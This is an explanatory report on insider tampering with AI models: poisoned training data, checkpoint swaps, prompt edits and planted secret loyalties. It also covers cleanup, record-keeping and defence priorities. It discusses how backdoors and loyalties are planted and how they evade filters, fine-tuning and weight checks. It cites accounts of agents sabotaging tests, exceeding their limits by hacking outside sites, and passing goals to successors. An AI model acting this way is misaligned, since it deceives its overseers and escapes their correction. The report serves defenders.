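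An insider who succeeds in planting training data then loses control of the result. The insider can usually undo a prompt edit, but may no longer be able to reach the copies of the planted data, and other teams may use those copies for models the insider never considered. The behaviour may also change along the way, as OpenAI's goblin habit did when it spread beyond the nerdy personality. With a secret loyalty, the principal (the person or group that the model serves) may also want different things in three years' time, or may have fallen out with the insider.

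Planted data also remains in the dataset as evidence. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour one politician in particular circumstances, then tested whether a language model could find the poisoned conversations. It rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. Where 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five with the highest rating were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three.

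Those counts are tiny, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged harmful acts, which made them much easier to recognise than the preferences planted by Draganov and colleagues, which got past nearly every filter. But a developer that keeps its datasets can search them again later with better tools. Someone who plants data therefore has to evade both current and future detection methods for as long as the file exists, whereas someone who edits a prompt mainly risks being caught through the logs.

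The longest-lasting route is also the most exposed to later training. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' software agents. An insider could prepare an alteration to withstand fine-tuning, but this would take more skill and time and involve more activity that colleagues might notice.

A durable change also gives defenders more chances to detect it, and they may need only one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than AI systems whose goals went wrong by accident. One is that defenders have to catch a loyalty only once per principal (the person or group the AI secretly serves). Presumably one discovery would tell them whose interests to look for in every other model.

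### Short aims and long ones

Some insiders need a covert change to work in only one conversation, for example to leak a set of credentials or slant a briefing before a negotiation. If the behaviour appears again after that, it only gives somebody another chance to notice. An insider with a grievance who wants to embarrass the company may not even care about staying hidden for long.

An insider who wants to favour one company's products or gradually shift public opinion needs a change that lasts, because a slight bias has little effect in any one answer but a large one over a year of them. Such an insider has more reason to swap the checkpoint or poison the training data than to edit the deployment, and to give the model a broad disposition rather than a narrow trigger.

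A short-lived alteration can still do lasting damage. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented case, set in late 2028, in which foreign agents corrupt a coding model that most large US technology companies rely on. Its developer discovers the problem after nine months. Withdrawing the model is easier than repairing the damage, because every system updated in those nine months may contain flaws that the model introduced on purpose. The expression for S leaves out this harm because it counts only the time the altered model is in use. For this kind of aim, a few months of wide reach could be worth more than years in a model that few people use.

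Durability matters most to an insider who wants power over much more capable future systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI more broadly capable than humans will enable a small group to seize power. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, another forum post, argues that the model someone compromises today probably won't be the one in use when the stakes are highest, so a secret loyalty would have to carry over to more capable successors. The post allows that an already very capable model could act alone, but it considers this less likely to come first, because an attacker would most plausibly plant a loyalty before models are that capable.

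### Carried by data, or passed on by a model

In the experiments with several generations, traits such as the liking for owls passed from one generation to the next as a side effect of training. Davidson's threat model adds a different mechanism, in which the altered model itself passes traits on.

Davidson's main scenario starts with a model that has a hidden goal of advancing one person's interests and spreading that goal to other powerful AI systems. The developer hands nearly all of its AI research to the model, which tampers with development so that future models share its loyalty. Eventually every advanced system from that company is loyal to the same person, and together they seize power. Davidson thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research. Forethought presents the note as rough work in which it has less confidence than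 usual.

One success might last indefinitely if a loyal model worked on its successor. A trait carried by data tends to fade a little with each generation unless the poisoned data is included again. A loyal model could restore whatever loyalty training had removed, so each generation might start with the loyalty at full strength.

The mathematics shows how much depends on the handover. Suppose that each model passes its loyalty to the next with probability q, and that the chain ends the first time this fails or somebody notices. The chance that the loyalty is still there after n handovers is qⁿ, and the expected number of altered models, including the first, is

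1 / (1 − q)

Let q be the probability that a loyalty survives each handover from one model to the next. With q = 0.8, the loyalty lasts for an average of five models, counting the first, and has a 33% chance of surviving five handovers. With q = 0.99, the average is 100 models. Saying that the loyalty lasts indefinitely therefore means claiming that q stays very close to 1 in every generation.

A chain with a lower q could still be dangerous if the models become more powerful quickly. If reach times authority grows by a factor g with each generation, the nth successor contributes (q·g)ⁿ times as much to the expected stakes as the first model. With q = 0.8 and g = 1.5, each generation contributes 20% more than the one before, even though it is less likely to have the loyalty.

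Proponents and sceptics disagree mostly about q. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, give reasons to think it could be high. They describe a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents with unintended goals influence the training of their successors and sabotage the tests that would reveal it. Their concern is goals that arise by accident, but a planted loyalty could pass to successors in the same way. Human oversight of these agents is already thin. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues also report that leading companies expect AI agents to be able to develop their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

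*How Secret Loyalty Differs* gives a reason to think that q could be kept low. A loyal model can favour its principal in too many small ways to list in advance, but to pass that loyalty to its successor it has to act on one of a few things, such as the training data, the weights, or the instructions and rewards that shape the next model. The author calls this a predictable chokepoint and concedes that watching it helps only if the monitoring models are not compromised.

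Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the first link in the chain exists yet, because they judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence needed to scheme for someone. They think models may gain these abilities in the near future. AI agents have since spread within laboratories, which makes their judgement of current models less secure. Pistillo and colleagues still find, however, that people set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo's team also cites recent cases in which agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The agents exceeded their limits in those cases, but this does not show that an agent would protect a goal by planting it in its successor.

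The evidence for the two mechanisms is therefore very different. Controlled experiments, the Gemini results and OpenAI's account of the goblins provide evidence that data can carry traits, though it is unclear how much of a trait remains after training at a commercial scale. There are only arguments that a model could actively pass on a loyalty, and no public case of it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs* proposes testing this by giving a model with an artificial loyalty access to a simulated development process and seeing what it tries to do. There seems to be no published result from such a test.

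Some related work is under way. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* proposes a research agenda that Forethought summarises in five parts:

- building models with known loyalties for other researchers to study;
- measuring how well existing defences work against them;
- finding out which methods of planting a loyalty are feasible;
- checking whether backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a safety classifier;
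- learning to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

The fourth part matters for the chokepoint argument, because a classifier that kept a backdoor might ignore the tampering it was supposed to report.

### Is a loyalty harder to plant than a backdoor?

*How Secret Loyalty Differs* argues that loyalties are hard to plant in the first place. If so, p is small and the long chain rarely begins. A backdoor only requires the model to link a trigger to an action, whereas a broad loyalty requires it to recognise opportunities, judge whether acting is safe, and choose an action that would help whoever it is loyal to. The post predicts that this would take much more data than the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

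One reader replied that planting a loyalty would be far easier than the post suggests. The reader argued that a large model already knows who a well-known principal is, what that principal wants, and how a person with a hidden allegiance behaves, because its training text includes many propagandists and disloyal employees. A small amount of training could then teach the model to adopt that familiar role in response to a cue. The author agreed that the model already has this knowledge, but thought it would be hard to get the model to pursue the goal dependably in situations unlike its training examples. Neither had tested this. If the reader is right, defenders are in a worse position than the post implies.

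Lamerton and Roger come closest to measuring this. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit the chosen politician, and to behave normally otherwise. After training on about 60,000 conversations, all three models gave this encouragement in roughly 70% of the test conversations where they were meant to. For comparison, the researchers gave the 7-billion-weight model an ordinary backdoor, a fixed phrase that made it declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples.

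This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Shortly after learning the backdoor, the model also produced the phrase on up to 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger, and the rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples. A backdoor selective enough to stay hidden therefore needed about a quarter as much data as the loyalty. Many of the 60,000 conversations also taught the model when to refuse, which helps hide the loyalty rather than instill it. The experiment still supports the claim that loyalty is harder to plant, but the difference in data may be closer to fourfold than seventyfold.

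The result also seems fragile. When an automated auditor that already knew the politician and the circumstances held the conversations, the three models showed the behaviour 40% to 50% of the time, and one untrained model gave answers that looked loyal even more often. Lamerton and Roger think their training produced an especially narrow behaviour and that a well-resourced attacker with better data could do more. A loyalty this narrow would do little to help a model recognise an unfamiliar chance to influence its successor during a research project. The study also measured the loyalty soon after planting it, so it gives no figure for survival or inheritance.

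According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, an attacker would most likely have an automated AI researcher plant the loyalty, which would also have to resist being trained out. These conditions are hard for an insider to meet today, but they would become easier as research agents improve. In the expression, p could rise over the same years as reach, authority and q.

### What insiders have been accused of so far

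Recent criminal cases involving employees of AI companies have been about stolen information. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or attempting to use an electronic device to intercept conversations. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that staff found a hidden recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, and that investigators believe he had put it there about two days earlier. The charge carries up to five years in prison. No court has ruled on the allegations, and authorities had not publicly established that any foreign government was involved.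 None of the accusations involves tampering with a model.

The alleged conduct is closer to a deployment change than to poisoned data because it was quick to set up and possible to undo. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors say notes suggest he planned to take the devices back before leaving the company. They also say a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his shares vested. If that is true, he expected to leave soon, and an insider in that position would have had little reason to choose a route that takes a year to have an effect and leaves a permanent record.

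The case also prompted questions about how much OpenAI's employees could see. Five people familiar with the company's practices told reporters that anyone with access to its main code repository could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one does not contain model weights. Reading the code might help an insider plan a change, but it would not by itself let anyone replace a checkpoint.

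## What durability means for defenders: cleanup, records and priorities

A developer that finds a corrupted dataset may have many things to fix, not just one as with an unauthorised prompt, because its engineers may already have trained several models on the data and reused text that those models wrote. The amount of cleanup depends on how many such steps came before the discovery and whether anyone recorded them.

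### A worked example: a poisoned preference dataset

Suppose a developer discovers that an insider planted 400 pairs in a preference dataset of 50,000, and that all 400 reward answers favouring one supplier's products. The developer used the dataset to train Model 1, then trained Model 1's weights further on other data to make Model 2. It then pretrained Model 3 from scratch on clean text and fine-tuned it on 200,000 answers from Model 2. Model 3 is now in service.

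Deleting the 400 pairs protects future models but does not change these three. Copies of the pairs may also remain in other files, since engineers often combine datasets into mixtures, as the Olmo team did. Someone would have to search every stored dataset for the pairs, including lightly edited versions, and review everything else their contributor added.

Model 1 learned from the pairs directly. A scoring model that the developer uses to grade answers during reinforcement learning may also have learned from them. If the developer kept that scoring model, it would continue to reward answers that favour the supplier long after the pairs were removed.

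| Where the alteration may be | What to find out | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Which files contain the pairs | Deleting them from every file |
| Model 1 and the scoring model | Which saved weights predate the preference training | Repeating the later training from those weights, and training a new scoring model |
| Model 2 | Which checkpoint its training started from | Repeating its training from the repaired Model 1 |
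| Text by Models 1 and 2 | Which datasets include it | Having a trusted model answer the same prompts |
| Model 3 | Whether that text reached only fine-tuning, or pretraining too | Keeping the pretrained weights and repeating post-training with the new answers |

The Olmo timetable gives a rough idea of how long repairs would take. Pretraining took 47 days, post-training about nine, and the updated version another 21 days of reinforcement learning. At that pace, rebuilding all three models on the same cluster would take about 39 days (9 + 21 + 9). If the developer also distrusted both sets of pretrained weights, repeating pretraining would add 94 days. If Models 1 and 2 have already been retired, the developer could repair Model 3 alone in about nine days, provided it has another trusted model to write the new answers.

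The order of repairs matters, because a team that started by retraining Model 3 on fresh answers from the old Model 2 would put the preference back.

The planted pairs show the developer what to look for, which most defenders don't know. The developer can ask each model to recommend suppliers under several system prompts and compare the answers with those of a model that never saw the pairs. Later training may have removed the preference from Model 2, in which case a test could save weeks of work. But a good result would clear the model of this alteration only, and an insider who planted one set of examples may have planted another.

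If the pairs had planted a backdoor with a rare trigger, Model 3 would be less of a concern, because such backdoors seldom pass to a student model through ordinary sampled answers. The developer could find the trigger in the pairs, measure the attack success rate in Models 1 and 2, and train both models to ignore it. In the decontamination experiments, though, removing one known backdoor sometimes left another working.

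### Reverting a prompt and withdrawing a checkpoint

Restoring the approved prompt takes minutes once somebody knows which version that is. Withdrawing a checkpoint takes longer because the developer must replace the altered file on every platform that serves it and deal with customers who fine-tuned their own copies. It must also still have the previous version and enough servers to run it. OpenAI's overnight rollback of GPT-4o for free users shows how quickly a prepared company can withdraw a model.

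After a developer reverses a prompt edit or a checkpoint swap, the altered model's conversations remain, and some may be queued as future training data. A developer that stores the prompt version and checkpoint with each conversation can remove only the affected ones. xAI could date Grok's edit to about 3:15 a.m., which suggests that it logged changes to the prompt. Without a log, a developer has to guess when the edit began, and will discard either too much data or too little.

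Any model that engineers trained from a substitute checkpoint needs the same treatment as Model 2.

### The records that cleanup depends on

Every step in the example relied on knowing what had gone into what. The necessary records are mostly small:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Each dataset's versions and hashes, with the author of every change | When did the planted examples appear, and who added them? |
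| The datasets used in each run | Which models trained on that version? |
| The weights each run started from, including merged checkpoints | Which models descend from an altered one? |
| The model and prompt behind each piece of synthetic data, and the teachers in each distillation | Which models learned from an altered model's outputs? |
| The rewards and scoring models used in each run | Could the behaviour return without any bad data? |

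A hash, like a checksum, shows whether a dataset has changed since the hash was computed, but not whether the dataset was clean at the time. If an insider plants examples before the team approves a dataset, its hash will still be valid. Recording who made each change helps more here, because investigators can see who added the examples and find that person's other contributions.

The records also need to outlast the models. If a company in DeepSeek's position had kept its training records for 12 months after each release, it would have deleted V3's records in December 2025, the month it released V3.2, whose weights descend from V3's. A safer rule is to keep records until the last model descended from the data, by any route, has left service.

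Storage is hardly an obstacle to keeping training data. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at roughly four bytes of text per token would fill about 60 terabytes, or a few large hard disks. Privacy may be a better reason to delete some of the data, particularly conversations that users expect a company to discard. The developer could then keep the hashes and the history but could no longer search the deleted text.

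### What official guidance recommends

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends much of this. It describes a signed, append-only ledger of changes to data, so that no single person can alter the data undetected. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, including revisions to the human feedback used in post-training. Developers should check the database's certificate each time a training run reads from it and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

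The guidance includes insiders among the threats and tells organisations to track which training data went into different model lineages. It doesn't set a period for keeping these records, and it accepts that organisations may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. Relevance is hard to judge for a dataset when models derived from it are still in use.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) mainly addresses defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure rather than AI laboratories. Most of these organisations use AI systems that somebody else trained. They can ask a supplier to certify that its training data contains no known compromised material, but they can't inspect the data themselves.

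Two pieces of the agencies' advice now look weaker. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, which the agencies say works only during training and only against small numbers of examples. Souly and colleagues later found that a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, however much clean text surrounded them. The other is a rule of thumb that gradual changes in a model's performance probably reflect a natural shift in its inputs, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. But OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more over several releases because of a fault in training, and an insider could also alter a model gradually enough for the change to look natural.

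NIST's taxonomy of attacks also covers what to do after one succeeds. In "poison forensics", investigators start from a model's misbehaviour and trace it back to the training examples responsible, which requires the developer to have kept those examples. To repair the model itself, NIST lists pruning (deleting parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning, but cautions that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. It considers attackers who control the training code or its settings especially hard to stop. OpenAI's faulty reward arose in that same part of the process, though by accident. NIST also calls supply-chain tampering with models a critical open problem.

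### Comparing a checkpoint with its base

In November 2026 Microsoft recommended a more specific check, comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and again after each update (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Its researchers had shown that someone with permission to modify a stored checkpoint could add a backdoor by changing fewer than ten of the network's neurons, without any training. The company has not seen attackers use the method.

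The comparison works because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a hand-made edit makes large changes in a few places. In a model whose weights form a million vectors of equal length, for example, fine-tuning might shift each vector by 0.1% of its length, while an insider shifts ten of them by 50%. Measured by squared length, the million small shifts add up to 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1 and the ten large ones to 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so the ten large shifts would account for 71% of the total change.

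A checksum, useful as it is at release, can't do this job, because every legitimate training run also changes the file.

Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model can still miss covert changes. Poisoned data alters weights through training, so the change may look like any other fine-tuning. If somebody had altered DeepSeek's V3-Base, comparing V3.1 with it would not have revealed the alteration, because both files would have contained it. A newly pretrained model has no base to compare with.

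Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also reports that advanced AI agents can spot anomalous edits to weights. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief of the software company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching the researchers' own edits doesn't prove the agents would catch edits by an attacker who had planned for such checks. Microsoft's principal researcher on the project concedes that no scan can prove a model safe.

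Microsoft had published figures for an earlier scanner, which looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. According to AI News (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarm on 13 about a quarter of the time.

Microsoft says it is working on provenance checks, automatic analysis of weights and cryptographic signatures for models on Foundry, its AI hosting platform, according to a Russian news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). Other companies have disclosed less. OpenAI says its goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing models' behaviour, and it evidently kept GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data in a searchable form, but it hasn't published how it records the lineage of its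 models.

### Remedies by cost and evidence

The costs below use the Olmo timetable, so a larger model would need more.

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before the next run | Low | Weak for subtle preferences, better for traits with recognisable words |
| Replacing a suspect model's answers | New answers, then fine-tuning again | Good for known traits, untested for unknown ones |
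| Further training on clean data | Hours to days | Mixed; weakens many ordinary backdoors but can leave prepared ones mostly intact |
| Training against a known trigger | Hours to days | Good in small models |
| Restarting from an earlier checkpoint | About 9 days | Sound if the checkpoint predates the alteration, but no published case |
| Retraining from scratch | About 56 days | Strongest, if the data is clean |

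Filtering takes little enough effort that a developer should do it anyway. It shouldn't be the only defense, because deleting the relevant examples barely reduced date confusion in the Gemini experiments. NIST adds that cleaning a dataset works best when the poison makes up a relatively large share of it, which a careful insider would avoid.

Further training lets developers keep the expensive training they have already done, but they can't tell whether it has worked if they don't know the trigger. Anthropic has warned that existing safety fine-tuning may not reliably correct deceptive behaviour.

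Restarting from an earlier checkpoint suits alterations that entered late, but it is almost useless against poison spread through pretraining text. If 250 planted documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average after about 0.4% of the run, or four to five hours into a 47-day pretraining run. Restarting from the last clean checkpoint would then be nearly the same as starting again.

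Despite the lack of real cases, there is some evidence that retraining from scratch works. Most of the experiments included a comparison model that was never exposed to the altered data or teacher, and it behaved normally. These comparisons are in effect small trials of retraining. But the researchers knew exactly which data to withhold, and a laboratory that retrains on a corpus it hasn't cleaned may reintroduce the alteration.

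### Training data or release first?

Defenders with limited staff disagree, at least in emphasis, about where to begin. The argument for protecting training data first is that damage there lasts and spreads. The NSA warns that bad data can compromise the models trained on it and any models built on those. Banerjee writes on his blog that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the final model. If so, the data is the best place to catch them.

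The opposite argument is that changes to deployment and release are easier to make and take effect at once. An insider can also test an edited prompt or a substitute model beforehand, which isn't possible with text planted for a future model. Davidson, in his note for Forethought, thinks swapping the model is probably the easier attack where companies don't reliably prevent it.

The public record supports the second view, though it omits any changes that went unnoticed. Both unauthorised changes known to have altered a public chatbot were prompt edits, and no insider is known to have changed a released model by poisoning its training data.

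Protecting training data does not stop an insider who can release a model trained elsewhere. If a company secures its datasets but not its release step, the insider can use the release step instead. Release checks also take little effort. A second person approves each change to the prompt, and the servers reject any file whose checksum doesn't match the approved one.

Once those checks work, poisoned data makes up a larger share of the remaining problem. In the illustrative comparison of the three routes, it accounted for 6.0 of a total score of 12.4, or 48%. Verifying weights at release cut the score for swapped checkpoints from 4.6 to about 0.5, which raised the share for poisoned data to 72%. The inputs were invented, so only the direction of the change means much.

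The advocates of data security are right that the work should start early, because a ledger covers only the data people add after it begins, while checking prompts protects a developer immediately. Laboratories will also keep training on data they collected earlier, as DeepSeek did with V3's text. Davidson says companies may need to start building this infrastructure well before the risk arrives. He also thinks they will more likely than not be tracking all their training data by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering. Better engineering could extend the ledger to new data quickly, but it couldn't reconstruct who had edited an old file if nobody had kept the history.

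He allocates about 55% of research effort to cases where companies prevent swaps and audit their models but don't track data, 40% to cases where they do all three, and 5% to cases where they don't prevent swaps. The last share is small because he regards swaps as purely a security problem, which machine learning research can't fix. This split doesn't cover how much a company's security team should spend on swaps.

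"Protecting the data" also covers two activities, inspecting data for poison and recording where it came from and where it went. Inspection takes a lot of work and, on present evidence, is unreliable against a careful attacker. Keeping records takes much less work, and it helps even when inspection fails because it shortens the search once somebody notices a problem. The evidence supports putting release checks first, records second and inspection third.

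Records matter most when releases come quickly. OpenAI took about four months to trace the source of its goblin problem, and GPT-5.5 began training before the search ended. A company that takes four months to find a cause and starts a training run every two months will begin about two more models on the same material during the search. If good records cut the search to two weeks, the company would usually find the cause before the next run began.
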